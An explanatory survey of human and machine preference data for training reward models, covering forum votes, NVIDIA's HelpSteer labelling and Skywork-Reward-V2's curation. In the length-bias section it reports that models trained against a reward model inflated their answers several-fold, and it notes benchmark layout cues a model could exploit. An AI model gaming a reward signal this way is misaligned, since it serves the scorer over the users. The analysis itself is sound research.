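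Before training, people checked each kind of constructed pair, and the team dropped any kind for which people preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time. For the research questions, at least three labellers judged each pair of machine-written answers, and the majority decided which answer was better.

The vote-only model's 38.3% is worse than chance. For instance, the labellers preferred GPT-4's answers to ChatGPT's 94% of the time, but the vote-only model matched their preference on only 28% of those pairs. Rosset and colleagues attribute the poor result to the different style of machine-written answers, noisy votes and a lack of off-topic answers in the training data.

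Style appears to be the largest of these in the table. Adding off-topic human answers lowered agreement slightly, while adding ChatGPT's answers raised it by 22 points. The ChatGPT pairs resembled the test, where some answers also came from models with search, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that kind of answer.

The full model's 66.8% was also slightly higher than the 65.4% GPT-4 scored as a judge, but GPT-4 rated 8.9% of the pairs as ties.

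The axioms added very little on WebGPT, where always choosing the longer answer would have been right 56.7% of the time. A public reward model from the OpenAssistant project reached 76.5%, but its training data included WebGPT's comparisons, so its score may partly reflect memorization.

### Votes as preparation for paid comparisons

Larger models learn more from votes. In *WorldPM*, a project by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 vote pairs from each of three sites. They tested how well it predicted which of two chatbot answers people had chosen in Chatbot Arena. Stack Exchange votes gave 62.8% accuracy, Quora votes 60.2% and Reddit votes 55.1%. ArmoRM, a public reward model, scored 60.2%.

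Reddit's figure is barely better than chance, which is a bad sign for SHP. However, Wang and colleagues drew random pairs of replies with different net votes, so applying Stanford's timestamp rule might have improved the figure. Votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone did as well as votes from the whole network. This conflicts with the Stanford team's warning about unrelated forums. Perhaps a larger model learns something more general than the preferences of one forum's users.

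Wang and colleagues then scaled up to 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and models of up to 72 billion parameters. More vote data steadily improved the models' ability to spot planted errors and answers that missed the point. The largest model also got better at recognising correct answers in mathematics and programming. But none of the models got steadily better at predicting people's subjective choices. The team suspect that the models' preferences differed from those of the judges they had to predict, because the models relied less on length as training went on, while some of the judges favoured longer answers.

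Their remedy, which Askell and colleagues had proposed in 2021, is to train on votes first and then on paid comparisons. After fine-tuning on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted Chatbot Arena choices correctly 66.7% of the time if it had first trained on votes and 64.8% if it hadn't. The difference was larger on mathematics answers, at 77.2% versus 69.9%. With 800,000 fine-tuning pairs, the gain on Chatbot Arena shrank to 0.8 points. Votes are therefore most useful to a team that can afford only a small number of paid comparisons.

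### Votes as a measure of writing

Votes are a more defensible measure of quality in creative writing, where no source can prove an answer right and much of the aim is to please readers. On 2,480 held-out pairs of stories, Fein and colleagues' best reward model matched the votes 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model they tried.

They also tested whether this held for machine-written stories. Two OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowdworkers compared the story the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. The crowdworkers preferred the highest-scored story 57% of the time and the lowest-scored 41%. The reward model's scores did partly match people's preferences, but the margin should have been wider between the top and bottom of 64 stories.

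Researchers have kept using these votes. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains reward models using human critiques, takes some of its training examples from LitBench and tests on the held-out pairs. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates generated stories with a prompt to pick which of two would get more upvotes on Reddit.

SHP now serves mostly as a test bed. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained language models on four of its forums, covering academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. They measured success by how often SteamSHP scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's. SteamSHP was trained largely on votes from the same forums, so a high count shows that the answers became more like those it predicts will be upvoted. People would still have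 to judge whether the answers became more helpful.

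## HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3: chat-log prompts with several labellers each

The Stanford team got Reddit's votes for free, but nobody knows who cast them or what those people were judging. For its HelpSteer datasets, NVIDIA instead paid several people to judge each pair and gave them long instructions. It also replaced forum questions with prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Forum users mostly ask for explanations, but chatbot users also ask for essays, bug fixes and translations, often over several turns, and a chatbot's reward model has to score all of these.

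*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a preference dataset of 9,125 pairs, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a second one of 40,476. Zhilin Wang is the first author of both papers.

### Choosing the prompts

HelpSteer2 drew on ShareGPT, the collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, and left out programming and languages other than English. HelpSteer3 added both, along with a separate science part.

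| Part of HelpSteer3 | Pairs | Source of prompts | Sampled by | Labellers from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | Topic and complexity | Scale AI |
| Science and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | WildChat | Topic and complexity | Scale AI |
| Code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Programming language | Scale AI |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Natural language | Translated |

The team used stratified sampling, sorting prompts into groups and drawing from each group separately so that small groups would not be missed by chance. They grouped ShareGPT prompts by language and sampled each language in proportion to its share of the corpus. The code part covers 14 programming languages, with Python making up 38%, and the multilingual part covers 13 natural languages, with Chinese making up 30%. They grouped WildChat prompts by topic and complexity. A simple random sample of WildChat would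 have consisted largely of requests for writing help.

NVIDIA used WildChat for the general and science parts of HelpSteer3 to avoid repeating prompts from HelpSteer2, which had drawn English prompts from ShareGPT. WildChat is also more than ten times larger than ShareGPT and about a year more recent.

The team filtered out unsafe prompts and personal information before labelling began. Labellers then had to skip many other tasks, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice, questions about events after July 2024, and anything that needed an answer of more than 2,000 words. A reward model trained on HelpSteer3 therefore gets almost no training in judging medical or legal advice, although people ask chatbots for both.

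### How licences shaped the answers

NVIDIA released HelpSteer3 under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that allows commercial use with credit. The goal of permitting commercial use shaped most of the other choices. Several earlier datasets used GPT-4 as the labeller, but OpenAI's terms of use can restrict what companies do with such data. ShareGPT and WildChat both carry licences that permit reuse, though the people who wrote the ShareGPT prompts did not choose that licence.

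The team generated the answers with 17 models that were popular in August 2024 and whose terms allowed commercial use. The models came from NVIDIA, Google, Mistral, Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, and had from 2 billion to several hundred billion parameters. Two of Mistral's models needed a separate contract before NVIDIA could release their answers. Two different models answered each prompt, so some pairs compare a very small model with a very large one. None of the answers came from the leading closed models of the time.

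Longer conversations posed another problem, because the logs also contain ChatGPT's replies. NVIDIA wanted no ChatGPT text in the dataset, even as context, presumably because of the same terms of use. So it kept the users' messages and had its own models write new replies. If a user had sent three messages, a model answered the first, then the second, and two different models each answered the third. Labellers saw the new conversation and compared only the two final answers.

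However, the user's later messages responded to ChatGPT's replies, so they may not fit the new ones. Suppose a user asked for names for a café and then wrote "I like the second one, design a menu for it". If the new reply suggests only one name, the second message makes no sense. The team read roughly 100 of these conversations before labelling started and judged such mismatches rare. They also suggest that a few odd conversations may teach a model to cope with ambiguous requests, but they did not test this.

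### What the labellers did

More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions labelled HelpSteer3. Science labellers needed a relevant degree, code labellers needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual labellers had to be fluent in the language. About 57% of the general labellers were in the United States. Of the code labellers, 25% were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

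Each pair in HelpSteer3 has three to five labels, so the average labeller contributed about 20 to 30 judgements to the released data. In WebGPT, five people produced half of the data. One person's taste therefore matters much less in HelpSteer3, but the typical labeller also had far less practice.

Each labeller rated both answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, clarity, complexity and length, and then compared them on this scale:

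| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −3 | Answer 1 is much better |
| −2 | Answer 1 is better |
| −1 | Answer 1 is slightly better |
| 1 | Answer 2 is slightly better |
| 2 | Answer 2 is better |
| 3 | Answer 2 is much better |

NVIDIA left zero off the scale to stop labellers from giving neutral ratings and to make them look harder for differences. A labeller who still found the answers equal had to rate the shorter one as slightly better. If both answers were very bad, the labeller could mark both as invalid.

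Labellers had to prioritise overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity. In the instructions' example about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, an answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names England and gets both details right. Code labellers also had to consider comments and coding style, and multilingual labellers had to penalise replies in the wrong language.

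Labellers explained each choice in one or two sentences. Unlike GopherCite's labellers, they could use a search engine to check facts. NVIDIA barred its labellers from using ChatGPT and similar tools, which Skywork's later project allowed.

### Turning several scores into one

NVIDIA combined the scores for each HelpSteer3 pair in four steps:

1. Discard the pair if any labeller marked neither answer as valid.
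2. Keep the three scores that lie closest together.
3. Discard the pair if those three scores span more than two points.
4. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.

| Scores | Three closest | Span | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | Average 1.67, so 2: answer 2 is better |
| −3, 1, 2 | −3, 1, 2 | 5 | Discarded |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | Discarded |
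| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | Average −0.33, so 0: a tie |

The last row shows that averaging can produce ties even though no labeller could choose one. In HelpSteer2, 22% of the pairs averaged out to zero. NVIDIA releases these pairs but does not train on them, which leaves 7,118 of HelpSteer2's 9,125 pairs.

Only pairs with three or four labels can fail the third step. A pair with five labels always passes, however badly the labellers disagree, because at least three of the scores must fall on the same side of zero, and scores on one side never span more than two points. If the scores are −3, −3, 1, 2 and 3, the rule keeps the last three and records that answer 2 is better, even though two of the five people thought answer 1 was much better.

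### Why the kappa is so high

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3, with 0.857 for the multilingual part and about 0.895 for each of the others. They calculated these figures only after removing the outlying scores and the pairs with the widest disagreement, and they give no figure for the original labels.

HelpSteer2 shows how much difference this makes. Its original labels had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest scores and discarding the 10% of pairs with too wide a span raised it to 0.843, and dropping ties raised it again to 0.878. (NVIDIA compares HelpSteer3's 0.890 with the 0.878, but HelpSteer3's figure includes ties, so 0.843 is the fairer comparison.)

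The filter would produce a high kappa even from random scores. If three labellers each pick one of the six scores at random, their scores fall within two points of each other 28% of the time. If we keep only those cases, the squared difference between two labellers' scores averages 1.47, whereas it would average 8.6 for unrelated scores with the same distribution. Weighted kappa, using squared difference as the measure of disagreement, is then 1 − 1.47 / 8.6, or 0.83.

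NVIDIA's labellers were clearly not guessing. If three labellers chose at random, the filter would discard 72% of their pairs. It discarded only 10% of HelpSteer2's pairs, although some had four or five labels, which made them less likely to be discarded. The original kappa and the share of discarded pairs are therefore better evidence about the labellers than the kappa of 0.890 after filtering.

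Dropping outlier scores may remove minority views as well as mistakes. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined the individual helpfulness ratings behind HelpSteer2, which run from 0 to 4. The ratings differed by at least two points on 43% of the answers, and 24% of the answers received both low and high ratings.

Filtering can still make sense for training, since a reward model that gives each answer a single score can't represent a split between labellers anyway. Filtering gives the model a cleaner target but hides how much the labellers disagreed.

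### Strong opinions and hedged ones

The general, science and code labels have two peaks, near −2 and 2, while the multilingual labels have one peak at 0, as HelpSteer2's do. NVIDIA uses the strength of a preference in training, so a subset with stronger labels has more influence per pair.

Wang and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Scale AI may have trained its labellers, deliberately or not, to give firmer judgements than Translated's labellers did. Or the multilingual prompts, which date from before April 2023, may have been easier, so the answers differed less.

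Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2, which has the single peak, so the company's habits would have had to change between the two projects. The code prompts came from the same old corpus as the multilingual ones but have two peaks. Having both companies label the same few hundred pairs would have separated the effect of the labellers from that of the prompts.

### Ratings against preferences

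HelpSteer2's labellers rated each of the two answers before comparing them, so NVIDIA could test whether ratings or preferences make better training data when both cover the same questions and answers. Earlier comparisons had used different questions and answers for each type of label, which made the effect of the label type hard to isolate.

Helpfulness ratings and preferences mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two answers' ratings and the preference between them. But when both answers had the same rating, labellers still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Preferences captured differences that a five-point scale was too coarse to record, which may be why Wang and colleagues got poor results when they tried to derive preferences from ratings.

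For the ratings, the team trained a regression model, which learns to predict each answer's helpfulness rating by minimising the squared error. For the preferences, they tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The ordinary one ignores how strong a preference is. The other two use its strength, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

margin loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

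scaled loss = −m × log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The margin loss, which comes from Llama 2, pushes the model to put at least m points between the two answers. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times. For such a pair, the losses are:

| Score gap in favour of the chosen answer | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
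| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

At a gap of 3, the scaled loss is close to zero because the model already ranks the answers correctly with confidence. The margin loss is still 0.69, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

The team tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 problems in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers. The ordinary and margin losses both gave 91.5%, and the scaled loss gave 92.7%. Regression on the helpfulness ratings gave 93.0%. Training the regression model further on preferences with the scaled loss gave 93.7%.

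Ratings and preferences therefore did about equally well once the preference model accounted for strength. The 0.3-point gap is too small to matter, especially as the team tested several saved versions of each model on RewardBench and reported the best. The regression model also had somewhat more data, because a tied pair still has two usable ratings. The gain from combining ratings and preferences is also small, but it fits the finding that preferences add detail that ratings miss.

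The choice between regression and Bradley-Terry may depend more on how the scores will be used. A score of 3 from a regression model means "mostly helpful" for any prompt, so a developer can discard every answer below a chosen score. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed meaning, and on RewardBench those from NVIDIA's best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

Training on the labellers' written reasons did not help. A model that learned to write out a reason before choosing reached 88.1%, while one that learned only to name the better answer reached 90.0%. The team cautions that the dataset was small and the reasons had no fixed form.

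NVIDIA had more success with written feedback a year later. HelpSteer3's labellers had also written a paragraph about each answer. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn these paragraphs into yes-or-no judgements, such as whether the code is readable. They kept a judgement only if the other labellers had raised a similar point, which reduced 1.2 million judgements to about 100,000. Reward models trained to answer these narrow questions beat Bradley-Terry models trained on matching data.

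### What HelpSteer3's reward models gained

NVIDIA's best HelpSteer2 model led the RewardBench rankings in October 2024 with 94.1%. By the time of HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues no longer trusted the benchmark, because the top models scored above 95% and some problems contained clues to the correct answer. In the mathematics problems, for instance, correct answers appeared in a box and wrong ones after a heading, so a model could score well by using the layout.

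HelpSteer3 switched to two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. For its chat problems, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and the wrong answer is a copy with an error added, sometimes by changing a single word. Each answer comes in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and bold text. In "easy" pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in "hard" pairs the wrong one does. JudgeBench tests whether a model can recognise correct answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

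The model that scored 94.1% on RewardBench managed only 70.7% on RM-Bench, and 48.0% on the hard pairs, where coin tosses would score 50%.

For HelpSteer3, the team used the scaled loss to train the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model on different parts of the data and on three older datasets.

| Training data | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual part | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
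| General, STEM and code parts | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| All four parts | 78.5% | 71.9% | 68.9% |
| STEM part | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| General part | 77.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Code part | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.3% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM preferences | 76.3% | 64.5% | 66.9% |
| Skywork preferences (2024) | 73.6% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

NVIDIA announced gains of about ten points over the best published reward models, which had scored 70.1% on RM-Bench and 64.3% on JudgeBench. About half of this came from the new data. Retraining on HelpSteer2 with the newer Llama model already gave 77.3% and 68.6%, and HelpSteer3 added about five points to each. On RM-Bench, those five points came from HelpSteer3's multilingual part alone, which is slightly smaller than HelpSteer2.

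The JudgeBench percentages are consistent with a test of 350 pairs, which would give each score a standard error of about 2.4 points. The lead of the three English parts over the older datasets is probably real, but the order of the rows in between could easily change on a different set of questions.

### Why more data made the model worse

A model trained on all four parts did worse on RM-Bench than one trained on only the multilingual part, and worse on JudgeBench than one trained on only the English parts. Adding data of similar quality should normally help.

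Wang and colleagues think the parts of the data gave conflicting signals about style, since the English and multilingual models respond very differently to long answers. This explanation is plausible for RM-Bench, which deliberately varies style, but less convincing for JudgeBench, where the largest drop was in general knowledge, from 70.8% to 63.0%.

The problem may come partly from reducing everything to one score. The team also trained generative reward models, which write a critique of each answer before scoring it. On JudgeBench, the generative model trained on all four parts scored 75.1%, compared with 73.4% for the one trained only on the English parts. Averaging 32 critiques per answer raised its JudgeBench result to 78.6%. But a single critique takes more than 100 times as much computation as an ordinary score, which makes such models impractical for most reinforcement learning.

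Surprisingly, the code labels also did not seem to help models judge code. A model trained only on them scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's code problems, below the 68.5% of a model trained only on science and mathematics. On JudgeBench's programming problems it scored 54.8%, the same as a model trained on HelpSteer2, which has no code prompts. Removing the code part from the full mixture raised the RM-Bench code score from 66.1% to 68.4% and left the JudgeBench programming score unchanged.

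The team suspects a mismatch between the labels and the tests. Both tests measure only whether a program works, while NVIDIA had told its code labellers to value comments and good style as well. If so, the labels may still be good for everyday programming, where colleagues have to read the code, but the team had no test to confirm this. The JudgeBench result is also fragile, because the benchmark's programming part appears to have only 42 pairs, and the code model got five fewer right than the model trained on all the English parts.

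### The length bias

The English model often preferred a long wrong answer to a short correct one. When Wang and colleagues gave it a short correct answer and a short wrong one from RM-Bench, it preferred the correct one 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when they replaced the wrong answer with a longer version. The multilingual model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Formatting had a smaller effect. When both answers were long, formatting only the wrong one lowered the English model's accuracy by 7.5 points and the multilingual model's by 4.0.

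The team traces this to the labels. In all four parts, the preferred answers were longer on average, but by different amounts. Setting those amounts beside each model's results on RM-Bench supports the explanation:

| Part | Extra length of preferred answers | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 3.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% | 6.5 |
| General | 8.7% | 90.4% | 67.5% | 22.9 |
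| STEM | 10.6% | 90.6% | 70.1% | 20.5 |
| Code | 19.4% | 94.0% | 52.2% | 41.8 |

The pattern is clear except that the general and STEM parts are in the wrong order. A modest preference in the labels became a strong one in the model. Length may not fully explain the pattern. The multilingual model was trained mostly on other languages but tested in English, so fewer style preferences may have carried over.

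Labellers may have been right to prefer longer answers, which often contain more useful information, and they were told to favour the shorter of two equally good answers. But the reward model learned to reward length itself, and the bias grew further when the team used the model for reinforcement learning. After training against the English reward model, Llama 3.3's answers on three common tests were between 3.4 and 3.8 times as long as before. Training against the multilingual reward model barely changed their length.

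When asked to write a folk tune in ABC notation, a plain-text format for music, the original model gave a tune and a short explanation. The model trained against the English reward model added an introduction to the notation, a line-by-line account of its choices, a list of software and five tips for composers. NVIDIA's team argues that such answers help beginners and are easy to skim, but admits that not every user would want them.

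The longer answers scored better on the usual measures. The score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model and only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. By this score, the multilingual reward model was less useful for training, although it did best on RM-Bench. But a language model judged the answers, and such judges often favour length. The English run also had 430 training steps to the multilingual run's 90, which gave it more time both to improve and to become wordy. Human judges and runs with the same number of steps would be needed to settle how much of the gain was real.

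Developers can reduce the bias without new labels. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how each pair in an older Skywork dataset affected a reward model's results on RM-Bench, then reweighted the pairs and trained again. The new model relied less on style, but its overall score for telling right answers from wrong ones hardly changed. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy pairs.

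### Where the scores stand now

HelpSteer3's results were the best on both tests in early 2025, but others have since scored higher. NVIDIA's models trained on yes-or-no judgements reached 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench that September. *Skill-RM*, published in June 2026, lists 92.8% and 80.0% for a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, about a ninth the size of NVIDIA's. *Skill-RM*'s own system, in which a language model works through a set of evaluation steps, reached 85.2% on JudgeBench.

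Researchers still use both tests. *RM-OPD* (October 2026) includes them among eight benchmarks for reward models and language-model judges. But scores on RM-Bench have reached nearly 93%, approaching the level at which NVIDIA stopped using RewardBench.

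## Skywork-Reward-V2: checking existing preference data again

The reward model that reached nearly 93% on RM-Bench comes from Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Skywork-Reward-V2* how they built its training data entirely from preference pairs that others had already published. They gathered 40 million pairs, checked the labels and kept 26 million. At first they tried generating new answers to the old questions, as WebGPT and HelpSteer had done, but doing so at this scale required more resources than they had.

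Simply merging the public datasets did not work better than using the best one alone. Skywork-Reward-V2 trained one reward model on each of 39 datasets and another on all of them together, then averaged each model's scores on seven benchmarks. The model trained on the merged data averaged 68.9%, slightly less than the 69.4% from the best single dataset.

### Which datasets went in

The pool draws on more than 40 sources from the Hugging Face website. In over 99% of the pairs, a language model wrote the question, the answers or both. Programming questions and requests for information make up 73% of the pairs, and more than 95% are in English.

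Liu and colleagues name only two of their sources, Skywork's own earlier set of 80,000 pairs and Preference 700K, which merges eight datasets. The most likely other sources are the 39 datasets they tested individually, which include all three HelpSteer datasets, two collections of Chatbot Arena votes, some of Anthropic's comparisons and a set based on ELI5. They mention neither WebGPT's comparisons nor Stanford's SHP, but either could have been included as part of a compilation.

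All the pairs that originally had human labels went into stage 1, which handled fewer than a million pairs. Older human judgements therefore make up at most about 2.5% of the 40 million.

### Stage 1: a small human-checked set guides the language models

Language models first wrote a short description of each pair in the stage 1 pool. Each description gave the type of task, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was, what qualities the user would want, and how to judge that pair. People who checked 500 of the descriptions agreed with the task type 96% of the time and the objectivity label 87% of the time, and they rated the judging guidance 4.0 out of 5 on average.

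The team then worked in rounds:

1. People verify some of the pairs, starting with Skywork's earlier 80,000. Their labels form the "gold" set. Language models label others, which form the "silver" set.
2. The team trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on the silver set and keeps the version that best predicts the gold labels.
3. For each gold pair, a program fetches similar pairs from the unchecked pool, and it fetches more of them where the reward model did badly.
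4. For each fetched pair, the program finds similar gold pairs and puts up to eight of them, with their human labels, into a prompt. Several language models judge the new pair, each more than once, and the team combines their verdicts.
5. New human labels join the gold set, new machine labels join the silver set, and the next round begins at step 2.

Stage 1 had eight rounds. The number of pairs fetched in step 3 depends on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the answer people preferred:

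k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5.

| Score gap in favour of the human choice | p | Similar pairs fetched |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 8 |
| 0 | 50% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 4 |
| 1 | 73% | 3 |
| 2 | 88% | 1 |

The number halves as soon as the model is barely right. Because of the rounding, even a confident correct prediction fetches one pair.

The search compares the conversations and their descriptions but leaves out the answers. If the reward model made a mistake because one answer was much longer, the search will find similar questions, but their answers may not differ in length.

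### Labellers with search engines and language models

Fewer than 20 people labelled the gold set over about nine months, and some were the paper's own authors, who worked without pay. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70.

Unlike HelpSteer3's labellers, Skywork's could consult many language models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1. They had to use a search engine to check facts, and for programming questions they had a language model run the code. They were not allowed to leave the decision entirely to a model.

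To save time, the team had language models judge in advance whether answers to objective questions were correct. Labellers also worked on objective, uncontroversial pairs first and discarded any pair they couldn't decide. The gold set therefore consists mostly of clear cases.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the extra help mattered. The same labellers checked three different sets of pairs, each with a similar mix of tasks, and the team trained a reward model on each checked set.

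| What the labellers had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new pairs | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus the written descriptions and guidance | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, language models and the full rules | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the labelling, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain is smaller than that, so it could be noise. The step from 0.4 to 1.1 is also doubtful, but the gain of 3.2 is probably real. People who saw only a conversation and two answers added almost nothing measurable to the published labels. WebGPT's and GopherCite's labellers could also read quoted evidence.

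The last step, which combined web searches, code execution, advice from language models and detailed rules, added 2.1 points. These four were not tested separately, so another team can't tell from this experiment which of them are worth using.

### Does a labeller with a language model give an independent label?

In a second test, described in the paper's appendix, the team relabelled the gold set in four ways and measured how often each new set of labels matched the original.

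| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that people and models together do better than either alone. But people using language models produced the original gold labels, so the table shows how closely each method reproduces the results of that procedure. This gives an advantage to methods that also combine people and models. In the last row, the examples came from the gold set itself, so the models could pick up the annotators' habits as well as their judgement.

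Unaided people disagreed with the gold labels on 19% of the objective pairs. Either the tools corrected mistakes that unaided people made, or labellers accepted some wrong answers from the language models. The first explanation is more likely for code, because running a program gives evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It is harder to tell when the labeller asked a model about a specialist subject. The team admit that labellers often weren't experts and that, for some pairs, language models with tools were the only practical way to find the better answer.

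A second opinion is most useful when its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose a language model is wrong on 10% of pairs and an unaided person on 20%. Both are wrong on only 2% if their errors are independent, but on 10% if the person always accepts the model's verdict, in which case comparing their labels reveals no errors. Skywork's labellers were somewhere in between. Language models wrote the labellers' guidance, often gave the first verdict, and later labelled the silver set under much the same rules, so a mistake the models shared could pass every check in stage 1.

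### Stage 2: filtering without people

Stage 2 used two reward models to check the published labels of the remaining tens of millions of pairs. One was the best model from stage 1, and the other, the gold reward model, was trained only on pairs that people had verified. A pair was kept if the gold reward model and at least one other judge agreed with its published label.

| Gold reward model | Best stage 1 model | Language models | Result |
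|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label | Agrees | Not needed | Keep |
| Agrees with the label | Disagrees | Agree | Keep |
| Agrees with the label | Disagrees | Disagree | Discard |
| Disagrees with the label | Either | Either | Discard |

The best stage 1 model only has to give the published choice a probability above 50% to count as agreeing with it. The language models judged only the pairs on which that model disagreed, which kept costs down. About 5 million pairs passed without a written description or a new label.

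People then judged a random sample of pairs and agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter had kept. When the team used two of Skywork's 2024 reward models as the filter instead, people agreed with 71%. Checking the gold set carefully therefore improved the labels kept in stage 2. Still, at 86%, about 3.6 million of the 26 million labels would differ from a person's choice, though some of those choices would be matters of taste.

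### When flipping a label helps

Liu and colleagues also reused some discarded pairs by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. People agreed with 92% of the swapped labels. An experimental 8-billion-parameter model averaged 88.6% on the seven benchmarks with these pairs in its training data and 85.8% without them.

Other researchers have had less success with flipping. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets, including HelpSteer2. They trained a language model directly on the cleaned pairs and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The most reliable method removed a pair when more than half of six public reward models disagreed with its label. This raised the average score on all four datasets. Flipping the same pairs lowered it on three.

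The results are compatible if Skywork's filter was better at finding wrong labels. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, labels that are right 92% of the time push the scores of similar pairs towards a gap of 2.4 in the right direction. When Skywork used its two 2024 models as the filter, people agreed with only 60% of the flipped labels, which would push the scores towards a gap of 0.4. Flipping does harm if fewer than half of the flipped labels are right. Yeh and Li didn't report how often their flipped labels were right, but their panel consisted of public reward models that had not been trained on Skywork's gold set. A team without a well-checked gold set would do better to remove suspect pairs than to flip them.

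### What each part of the process added

The team ran most of their ablations, which leave out one part of the process at a time, on an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the small starting set.

In a single round of stage 1, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled pairs as examples raised it by another 0.9 points.

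A longer comparison covers all eight rounds:

| Training data | Starting set | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by language models and a reward model | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus flipped pairs | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtering guided by people | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus flipped pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Over eight rounds, automatic filtering added 2 points compared with no filtering, so the 0.1-point gain from a single round understates its benefit. Human guidance added nearly 5 points more, and flipping made much difference only with that guidance. The comparison may underestimate the value of human guidance, because the automatic version reused pairs that the main process had chosen partly with human labels.

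The language models of the time may also have limited automatic filtering. Early rounds relied on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the team couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models on that much data. The 0.1 result applies to those judges, and today's models might do considerably better.

For a smaller team, the most useful result may be that 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early version, were enough to train a model that beat the best earlier public reward model. However, the paper's example of a $50,000 budget allots $25,000 to 50,000 human labels and $25,000 to 500,000 machine labels, which leaves nothing for filtering the several million more pairs the plan also includes.

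### How far to trust the benchmark gains

The finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8% on the seven benchmarks, 12 points above the previous best public reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. That lead is too large to be plausibly explained by noise, but the smaller differences in the ablations are less certain. Human curation added 2.3 points in one experiment and 3.2 in another, presumably with the same rules, so the result of a single round can easily be off by a point.

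The base model also matters. Training on the same 26 million pairs gave 85.8% with Llama 3.1 and 79.3% with Qwen3, although both models have 8 billion parameters.

With 40 million public pairs, the training data could easily include some of the benchmark questions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork had already removed 4,957 pairs from its 80,000-pair set because they overlapped with RewardBench. For the new pool, Liu and colleagues removed every pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark question. They then searched both questions and answers for shorter matches, down to 5 words. A language model reviewed those matches and found no real overlap.

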